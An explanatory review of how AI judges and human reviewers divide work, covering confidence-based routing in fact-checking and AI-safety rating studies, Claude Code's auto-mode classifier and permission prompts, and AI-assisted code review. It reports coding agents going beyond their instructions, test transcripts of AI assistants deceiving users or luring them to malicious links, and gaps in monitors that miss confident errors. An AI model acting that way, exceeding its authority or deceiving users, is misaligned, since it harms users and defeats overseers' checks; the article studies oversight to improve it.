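Developers use these ratings to train models, to measure finished ones, and to look for harmful behaviour in models already in use. In a common training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones the raters preferred. Mistakes in training ratings are especially damaging, because a model that is rated highly for answers that only look right will learn to give more of them.

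Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model to judge a model's answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that AI judges make systematic errors, such as favouring an answer because of its position. Most developers still treat the verdicts as correct or apply simple fixes.

### Turning repeated verdicts into a confidence score

A language model can give different verdicts when it rates the same answer several times. Confidence-based routing uses this variation to decide which answers a person should rate:

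1. The judge rates the same answer many times.
2. The system takes the most common verdict.
3. It calculates the share of verdicts that agree with that one, and uses this share as the judge's confidence.
4. It accepts the verdict or defers to a person, depending on the routing threshold.

Suppose an AI judge rates a sentence 50 times as either accurate or inaccurate. If 45 of the verdicts are "accurate", the confidence is 90% and the system would probably accept the verdict. If only 28 are, the confidence is 56%, close to the minimum of 50%, and a person would probably rate the sentence. Some systems instead prompt the judge for a numerical confidence score.

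### Fact-checking 1,918 sentences

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this method at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from replies that the Gemini chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for this task. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted results, which left an average of about 33 verdicts.

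They also recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, to rate the sentences without AI. The recruits had passed a general competency check but were not chosen for skill at fact-checking. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among an average of 5.5 people per sentence was right 80.6% of the time, and the AI was right 87.7% of the time.

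The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these, while the human majority was right on 71.3%. Using the human votes for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, better than either alone. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

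These results also show how much harder the remaining cases were, a comparison the wildlife experiment lacked. The overall figures imply that the human majority was right on about 82% of the 1,638 sentences the AI would have kept, and its accuracy was about 11 points lower on the deferred sentences. (An appendix gives the majority's overall accuracy as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, which would make the gap about 16 points.) The same group of raters worked through both kinds of sentence together, so the gap comes from the sentences and not from a loss of skill or any message about deferral.

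### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested what to show people rating the deferred sentences. They divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without AI, and each of the others saw a different selection of the judge's output. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 deferred sentences for three of the groups. The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other figures.

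| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts made raters do much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out because the AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences. On sentences where the AI was confident, and usually right, showing raters the same information might have helped more than it hurt.

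Search results and quotations were the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. Raters could use the AI's research and still reach their own conclusion. Like every group with AI help, they took longer over each sentence than people working alone.

Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. They were not significantly more accurate overall, and those who saw the AI's verdicts still followed its mistakes.

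To measure the effect on the whole system, the researchers collected more ratings from 264 people who saw the search results and quotations. Their majority votes were right on 84.5% of the deferred sentences, which raised the system's accuracy from 89.3% with unaided ratings to 91.3%. The unaided ratings came from the first round, but people from earlier rounds could take part in this one, so some of the two-point gain may be due to practice.

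### What practice changed

In a later round, individual raters from the same pool working without AI were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 deferred sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the unaided group in the second round. Practice seems to have helped about as much as the search results and quotations had.

The quotations no longer made a significant difference for these more practised raters. The whole system reached 90.3% accuracy with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw the quotations. Showing the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the deferred sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Help that suits raters when they begin may therefore be useless or harmful to them a few months later.

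In the middle rounds, people had rated only sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower. Their improvement is a small sign that rating only hard cases can build skill rather than erode it, as Bainbridge feared. However, some had also practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks, and the weaker raters may have dropped out.

### Routing across nine sets of questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller benefit on a wider range of work. The researchers assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, including graduate-level science questions, questions about long stories, factual searches, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving the user. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times. The researchers dropped one source because the AI got 98.3% of it right, used some of the other items to set the thresholds,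 and tested the result on 952 items.

The AI was right on 68.9% of the test items, and a majority vote of about three people was right on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, or about four more correct answers. The study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from chance.

On the 122 test items where the AI was least confident, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%. This comparison favors the AI, because its answer came from a vote among 20 attempts. A majority vote among people was right on 35.2% of the items, only three fewer than the AI.

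There was also little for people to correct, since they were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. The overall scores imply that the AI was right and people wrong on roughly 28%, so people who took over items at random would spoil about three correct answers for each mistake they fixed.

### When handing over cases helps

A short calculation explains why routing helped in one study and hardly at all in the other. Deferral changes only the answers to deferred cases, so its effect on overall accuracy is:

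gain = share of cases deferred × (people's accuracy on those cases − AI's accuracy on those cases)

For Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task, the gain is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 points. If Xu and colleagues had sent all 122 of their lowest-confidence items to people, the result would have been 0.128 × (35.2 − 37.7), a loss of about 0.3 points. They gained 0.4 points because their best rules deferred fewer items.

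The next table separates the cases on which the AI was least confident from the others. The figures for the other cases are calculated from the overall results.

| Cases | Human majority | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, 1,638 confident | 82% | 92% |
| Fact-checking, 280 deferred | 71% | 61% |
| Mixed questions, 830 others | 52% | 73% |
| Mixed questions, 122 least confident | 35% | 38% |

In both studies, the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, but the AI's accuracy fell further. In fact-checking, it fell below people's accuracy. On the mixed questions, the AI started so far ahead that it stayed slightly more accurate than people even on the hard cases.

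Deferral therefore helps only if the confidence score selects cases on which people are more accurate than the AI. A score that carried no information would select cases at random, and people would be as accurate on them as they are overall. In the fact-checking study, sending 280 random sentences to people would have lowered accuracy by about one point.

The confidence scores that Xu and colleagues tested on the deception tasks were almost that useless. They measured how often a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one, and every method they tried came out close to 50%, the rate expected by chance. Adjusting the scores to match the AI's average accuracy cannot fix this, because right and wrong answers would still have similar scores.

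A later study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), suggests that even when people have plenty to contribute, the main obstacle can be identifying which cases to give them. It used ratings from 416 people on 3,957 items related to AI safety. Majority votes of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. The majority vote was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so always picking the correct source when there was one would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

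The routing rules fell far short of that. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and rater group, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, even though the researchers counted only the best rule for each combination. Combining Sonnet with unaided people raised accuracy on the test items from 67.0% to 68.0%, but perfect choices would have added 12 points.

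A system could instead choose between the human and AI answers based on the type of question. Xu and colleagues noticed, for example, that people were better at spotting an assistant that coaxed personal details out of a user, while the AI was better at spotting suspicious links. Shi and colleagues wrote such patterns into instructions for a language model that made the choice. On average, it did no better than using the AI alone, so patterns from one set of tasks may not hold in another.

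### Confident mistakes that no person sees

An AI judge can give the same wrong verdict every time. In the fact-checking study, the AI made about 236 mistakes, and more than half of them (about 125) never reached a person because the AI's confidence was above the threshold. Even if raters had made no errors on the 280 deferred sentences, the system's accuracy would have been about 93.5%.

Raising the threshold would send people more of the AI's confident mistakes, but also many more correct verdicts. Jain and colleagues found no benefit from thresholds above about 74%. Their raters were right less often than the AI on its confident verdicts, so replacing those verdicts with human ones would have added more mistakes than it removed. Finding the confident mistakes requires a different method, such as checking a sample of the cases the AI decided alone.

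Newer judges have the same problem. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that GPT-6's confidence was at least 90% in 25% to 41% of the cases where it chose the worse of two answers. A system that accepted every verdict with that much confidence would accept all of these mistakes. The paper's own system sends uncertain cases to a stronger AI judge instead of a person, which is cheaper but doesn't catch mistakes made with high confidence.

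Some of the missed mistakes concern safety. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, the judge had to decide whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or refuse it. Sonnet made 39 mistakes on dangerous instructions that people would have corrected, but its five answers agreed each time, so the system kept its judgment. Across three sets of safety and deception tasks, three routing methods all missed the same 59% or so of the corrections people could have made. On the other five sets, the share missed by all three was only 3% or 4%.

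Adding more AI judges may not be enough, because they can agree on a wrong answer. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) describes such cases as blind spots for many evaluation methods. The paper's alternative also accounts for how the verdicts change when the input changes slightly, and it was better at finding risky cases on which the judges agreed. A person is more likely than a second model to have different weaknesses from the first model. Shi and colleagues found that people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini 3 Flash did on seven of eight sets of tasks, although people were less accurate than Gemini overall.

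Asking the judge how sure it is can be worse than counting its verdicts. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, had a GPT-5.6 model predict the results of rolling weighted three-sided dice. With no information about a die, the model stated an average confidence of 91 out of 100. When told only that the die was weighted, it stated an average of 0.4, although its predictions were about equally far from the truth in both cases.

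### Doubt about questions that divide experts

An AI judge may be unsure because it lacks knowledge or because informed people disagree about the answer. In the second case, another human rating adds an opinion but does not settle the disagreement.

Lail tried to separate the judge's lack of knowledge from disagreement among people, using 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. When only a limited number of extra labels could be added, choosing the pairs where the judge seemed to lack knowledge removed 83% more error than choosing the pairs with the most total uncertainty. But a much simpler rule, picking the pairs with the fewest existing labels, worked about as well. The distinction matters for reviewers because even a skilled one can't settle contested questions by trying harder. A queue full of them calls for a clearer policy or a larger panel.

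Developers can also let an unsure judge search the web and try again, as in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), so that only the cases it is still unsure about go to a person. This should reduce the number of deferred cases, but it may also remove the ones that people handle best. On one set of factual questions, Xu and colleagues found that all 12 items that people got right and the AI got wrong were simple ones that a single search could answer. A person who receives only the cases that searching didn't resolve has a harder job and a smaller advantage over the AI.

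### Candidate answers, subtasks, debate and critiques

Researchers have tried several other ways to help raters. Xu and colleagues, for example, showed people the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the 122 items where the AI was least confident, this raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came when the AI's top answer was right. When that answer was wrong, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and people still adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time.

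Shi and colleagues improved the design by showing three candidates in random order and hiding the AI's confidence, but raters still seemed to copy its mistakes. On items that Sonnet got wrong, the human majority was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the candidates. Their raters saw candidates for every item, not just the uncertain ones, which may be why the harm was greater than in the earlier study.

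In one example, an AI assistant answered as if the user were male, then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three people who worked alone correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet judged it not deceptive with 95% confidence, and two of the three people who saw Sonnet's candidate answers agreed.

Another approach splits a question into smaller ones and asks people only about the parts where the AI is unsure. In Xu and colleagues' test, this worked well when the parts were independent. The human majority's accuracy rose from 45% to 55% on factual questions that required several searches (20 items) and from 37.5% to 62.5% on questions about long stories (16 items), but these samples are small.

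On all 17 deception items, however, splitting the task produced the wrong answer. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussing gardening tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The AI splitting the task divided it into ten questions about topics such as weeds and groundcover plants, and none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A person can answer every question correctly and still miss the deception if the AI leaves out the question needed to detect it.

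Shi and colleagues required the AI to explain how each part related to the overall task. Their version raised the human majority's accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5% overall, but lowered it from 36.2% to 21.8% on items that Gemini got wrong. On one set of questions, the AI had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people were mostly checking its work. They were monitoring the AI again instead of deciding deferred cases, and they showed the automation bias that often comes with monitoring.

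These before-and-after figures are less reliable than they look, because Shi and colleagues could not confirm that they had assigned people to the groups at random. Some of the help also came from an AI that could not search the web, while the AI it was compared with could.

Jain and colleagues tested debate, in which an AI gives raters one argument that a sentence is accurate and another that it is inaccurate. Raters did not follow the AI's mistakes, but they were no more accurate than people working alone (64.9% compared with 67.3%, a difference that could be due to chance). They may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help. The model also had no training in arguing both sides. Shi and colleagues concluded from earlier research that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge does not, for example because only they have read the text.

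In their review, they were similarly cautious about critiques, in which an AI points out possible flaws in an answer. CriticGPT, a model designed to find bugs in AI-written code, made individual people more accurate, but people working with it still did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

### Crowd workers, experts and newer judges

All three of the main studies used crowd workers, so their results are less informative for a developer who employs specialists. A chemist would presumably do better on graduate-level chemistry than the people Xu and colleagues recruited, who got fewer than half of the science questions right. A gain depends partly on people's accuracy on the deferred cases, so the same routing rule could fail with crowd workers and succeed with experts.

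Similar crowds can produce different results. Xu and Shi both recruited people with experience of AI work through Prolific, and both used a set of 106 transcripts in which an AI agent might be secretly carrying out a harmful task. The human majority was right on 42% of the transcripts tested in Xu's study and 61% in Shi's. Differences in the instructions, the interface or the transcripts tested might explain this. Xu's participants could also consult other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them completely, so "unaided" people may sometimes have repeated a chatbot's mistakes.

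The AI judges also differ in age and strength. Gemini 1.5 Pro was much older than the models in the 2026 studies, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash are smaller, cheaper members of their families. If a newer fact-checking judge were right on more than 71% of the 280 deferred sentences, passing them to the first group of raters would make the system less accurate. But a newer judge would probably be unsure about different sentences, and these results don't show how well people would do on those.

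Shi and colleagues had to search for tasks on which people could still help. They kept only those on which a test model scored below 70%, and rejected two sets because models already got about 96% right. The 12.7% of items that people could correct therefore comes from work chosen because it was hard for AI. On a task where the judge is right 96% of the time, people could correct at most 4% of its verdicts, and they would first have to identify which verdicts were wrong.

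Measuring the benefit will also get harder. To know whether people are more accurate than the AI on deferred cases, a developer needs correct answers for those cases, which now usually come from better-trained people. Jain and colleagues expect these answers to become harder to collect as AI improves. Without them, a developer could not tell whether a rater who disagreed with the judge had corrected it or made a new mistake.

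## Approving the actions of coding agents and reviewing their code

A coding agent is an AI program that edits files, runs commands and tests its own work until it finishes a programming task. While the agent works, its user approves or refuses individual actions, such as deleting a folder. When the agent finishes, the user or a colleague reviews the code before it becomes part of the product. The effect of an agent's command may depend on dozens of earlier steps, whereas someone rating a single AI answer can see the whole case. Companies have begun to automate the easy part of both jobs.

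### How a product decides when to ask

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default, starting with individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the software sorts the agent's actions:

1. It allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, and most actions that the user has approved in advance.
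2. It allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect them later through version control, which records every change.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier, an AI model that judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it.

The classifier first makes a quick check that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about any action it flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

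When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. The user has to step in only if the agent asks, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode therefore leaves very few cases to people. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an arrangement that leaves more cases to people. Rules block the most dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest.

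When Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, it missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly counted it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves.

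### How often people approve, and what they miss

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts when Anthropic first described auto mode. The figure had risen to 97% by the time of *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual actions.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97 prompts in 100 are harmless, an attentive user should approve 97 of them. A user may also reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they think it is harmful.

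To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each tester's coding session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers knew that they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. When run on the same 1,053 prompts, auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. But Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. People who click quickly may get through more prompts, so those who saw a dangerous command late could include more careless testers.

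The results also show that a person would add little to the filter. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and testers had refused only 6 of those (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). As with the wildlife photographs, the cases the AI got wrong were harder for people too. If the testers had checked every command that auto mode allowed, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

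Developers working on their own code have more to lose than paid testers and might be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in auto mode, although small design choices are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The experiment does not show how well a careful expert would do on a few high-stakes commands, which is the work Anthropic still recommends leaving to people.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, and anyone who followed Anthropic's advice would have kept manual approval for the riskiest work.

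### What experienced users do

Many people had stopped approving individual actions before auto mode became the default. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Without an automatic filter, these users' agents would often run with no check at all.

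An earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, looked at how this changes with experience. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 or more did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%.

Experienced users seem to move from approving actions to monitoring the agent. The rise in interruptions suggests that they are still paying attention, but not necessarily that they catch more dangerous actions. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one without interrupting, and many interruptions may only correct the agent's direction. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces part of the report, adds that manual approval was the default, so some of the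 change may come from users adjusting the settings to suit themselves. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session.

### Whether fewer prompts bring more care

The usual argument for automatic approval is that people will look more closely at the few prompts that remain. The fall in refusals after 50 prompts indirectly supports this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested it more directly by asking 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

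One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For another group, an AI model allowed 8 harmless actions and left the group to decide on the other 10, including all 7 that went too far.

| | Asked about every action | AI allowed 8 actions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 |
| Share of prompts that went beyond the request | 39% | 70% |
| Average time per prompt | 7.9 seconds | 12.0 seconds |
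| Approval of the 7 actions that went too far | 40.3% | 46.1% |

People who saw fewer prompts spent longer on each, but they approved slightly more of the actions that went too far. The extra time may only reflect a harder mix of cases, because the AI had removed some of the easy decisions. The difference in approval could be due to chance. The margins of error for Yan's other comparisons, which involved groups of similar size, suggest that the true effect of fewer prompts could range from a clear loss of caution to a gain of several points.

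The simulated day was also too short to test the main argument. Participants spent about 11 minutes on the whole study and saw at most 18 prompts, whereas a developer may see hundreds. The participants' approvals also had no real consequences.

A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. This figure leaves out people who had banned a kind of action outright, so it can't be fairly compared with the other groups' figures. People in all three groups reported feeling a similarly high level of control, so those reports could not be used to tell which system protected them best.

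### What the prompt tells the user

A person can read every prompt carefully and still not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems caused by agents. In 80 reports the user had turned approval off, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

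Explaining approval prompts better may help more than showing fewer of them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared a log of the agent's actions with a prompt that used the same evidence to state the consequences of approving. People who saw the consequences approved fewer unsafe actions, understood them better and decided faster, although the sample was too small to be sure about the difference in approvals. A prompt like this restores some of the context that a user loses when an agent works alone, but it could mislead the user if the AI describes the consequences wrongly.

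### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

Code review gives people more time and information, but agents can produce code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. They reached the target after ten months.

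| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while its pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier size, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. The share that nobody reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, which, given the growth in the total, implies roughly nine times as many unreviewed pull requests as before.

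A reviewer who approves a good change without comment may have read it closely and had nothing to add. But when comments stay constant and silent approvals double, reviewers most likely had no more time for careful work than before.

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also received about 9% more human comments, but did not go through more rounds of revision. AI-written code may be somewhat harder to review, but the labelled changes may also have been more complex for other reasons, so this is not firm evidence.

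Overall delays eventually fell, mainly because fewer changes waited for a careful human review. Among changes that a person commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at its peak and still about 73 hours in 2026.

Something similar may happen outside companies. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports that, for changes submitted by contributors from outside a project, the odds of a human review were 63.7% lower if an agent had written the change. For instance, if people reviewed 80% of the changes written by humans, they would review about 59% of those written by agents.

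### Why reverts miss faults

Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out that reviewers missed more faults than before.

Developers revert a change only if someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is better than repairing it. A count of reverts therefore leaves out undiscovered security holes and code that works but will be hard to maintain. Like successful appeals in content moderation, reverts reveal only the mistakes that someone has noticed, and a company that reads less of its code may notice fewer.

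Developers may also repair faults instead of reverting them. After adjusting for differences between developers, the researchers estimated that bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. Developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change, but their likelihood of submitting a new feature rose by almost the same amount. They seem to have been busier in general rather than repairing more of their own mistakes.

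### Letting AI approve the simple changes

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves low-risk code changes and leaves the rest to people. RADAR excludes certain sensitive code, then uses a model to rank each change by how likely it is to cause a serious failure. By default, a change written by a person must rank among the safest 5%, while changes from some trusted automated tools can qualify if they rank among the safest 50%. A language model also reviews the code, and its confidence score that every part of the change is safe must be at least 8 out of 10.

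RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use. Developers reverted these changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and they caused serious failures at a fiftieth of the rate. Much of this gap may come from selection, because RADAR chooses changes it rates as low-risk, which should cause less trouble even if its review adds nothing. A fairer test would compare them with equally low-risk changes that people had reviewed. The paper's claim that RADAR cut the median time to complete a change by "over 330%" cannot be right, because a time cannot fall by more than 100%.

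Adams and colleagues did not measure how well people reviewed the riskier changes left to them, but their risk model gives an idea of how different that work could be. In one example, the model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause serious failures. A reviewer who read only the flagged changes would meet dangerous ones six times as often as before, which might help them stay alert. But the model would leave 40% of the dangerous changes unflagged. For this reason, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), which proposes a similar "fast lane" for simple changes, recommends a further check on the routing decisions.

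Engineers also learn about a shared codebase by reviewing each other's work. Adams and colleagues consider the loss of this knowledge acceptable so far, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but they warn that the loss could stop being acceptable as RADAR takes on more.

### Whether supervising agents erodes the ability to do it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that, beyond the workload, "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than a person can follow them, so the person starts to rely on shortcuts. The person also does less of the underlying work, so their skills fade, as Bainbridge predicted. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve without much thought.

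The paper's direct evidence on coding agents is mostly about the shortcuts. It cites a 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Another 2026 study, by Catalan and co-authors, found early evidence that engineers supervise coding agents mainly through quick, automatic thinking. The paper also quotes personal accounts, one of which calls the work "stultifying". This evidence suggests that people supervise agents poorly, but not that they have become less able to supervise them well.

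The paper's evidence for the loss of ability comes from research in other settings. It cites the Polish colonoscopy study, whose result later studies did not reproduce, as well as work on older automation and an experiment that measured brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot. These findings make the argument plausible, but writing an essay is very different from checking an agent's commands.

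The newer data on coding fits other explanations at least as well as it fits a loss of skill. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, which points to fatigue or inattention, since skill does not fade that quickly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers commented on a smaller share of changes as their load doubled, perhaps because they ran out of time. A break or a smaller workload might solve either problem but would not restore a lost skill.

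Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The rise in interruptions among experienced users gives the objection some support, though, because it suggests that people learn when to step in.

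Others argue that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can make people trust a wrong answer, and that no interface can replace rest or practice. The last objection is that better-trained AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on people's approval cannot correct for careless approval.

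Companies could collect much better evidence. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that little is known about how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' work to see whether people catch them, much as Anthropic did with its paid testers. A company that repeated this test with the same developers over several months, and also tested them after a rest and without an agent, could begin to tell whether reviewers miss errors because they are tired or because they have lost their skill.

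## How to divide cases between AI and human reviewers

To compare ways of dividing cases, imagine a team that checks 10,000 answers a day from a language model. An AI judge decides alone whether 9,000 of them are acceptable and defers the other 1,000 to human reviewers. A reviewer needs three minutes for a deferred case and one minute for an ordinary one.

### Set the routing threshold band by band

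The AI judge should defer a case to people only if they are likely to do better on it. Accuracy on all 10,000 answers is a poor guide to when that is true, because people can be less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the cases it is unsure about, as in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues.

To set the threshold, the team can take a sample of answers from each band of the judge's confidence and have reviewers rate them without seeing its verdict. When there are only two possible verdicts, specialists need to settle only the disagreements. One side must be right in each of those, and cases on which both agree don't affect the comparison. Suppose the results for the 2,000 least confident cases look like this:

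| Judge's confidence | Cases a day | Judge correct | Reviewers correct | Change in correct decisions if people decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 500 | 55% | 70% | +75 |
| Second lowest | 500 | 70% | 76% | +30 |
| Third lowest | 500 | 82% | 80% | −10 |
| Fourth lowest | 500 | 90% | 84% | −30 |

Deferring the two lowest bands to human reviewers adds 105 correct decisions a day. Deferring all four adds only 65 and sends them twice as many cases. Reviewers are still more accurate than the AI judge across all four bands, at 77.5% compared with about 74%, so a team that looked only at the averages would defer too many cases. The threshold should be where reviewers and the AI judge are equally accurate.

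A small sample can put the dividing line between AI and human cases in the wrong place. If reviewers and the judge disagreed on 30% of the cases in the second band, a sample of 500 would be barely large enough to confirm a six-point lead in accuracy, because the margin of error would be about plus or minus five points.

Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) simulated two thresholds for removing low-risk scans from radiologists' work. The simulation used 114,229 old mammograms from one American centre, 864 of them from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. Its count of missed cancers left out those that radiologists had also missed at the time, since removing those scans would not have lost any detections.

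| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Scans removed | 36% | 75% |
| Cancers among the removed scans | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers that radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Unnecessary recalls avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |
| Cancers that radiologists had missed among the remaining scans | 129 | 66 |

The higher threshold gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Choosing a threshold this way is common, but it ignores how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman. Radiologists might make up for the lost cancers by reading the remaining scans better. To do so at the lower threshold, they would have to find 30 (23%) of the 129 cancers they had missed in those scans. At the higher threshold, even finding all 66 they had missed would leave 75 more missed cancers than before.

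Bernstein and colleagues illustrate their method by assuming that reviewers improve by 30%, which would leave no extra missed cancers at the lower threshold and 121 at the higher one. They stress that the true improvement is unknown. A team that expects its reviewers to do better with fewer cases should calculate how much improvement it is relying on, then measure whether it happens.

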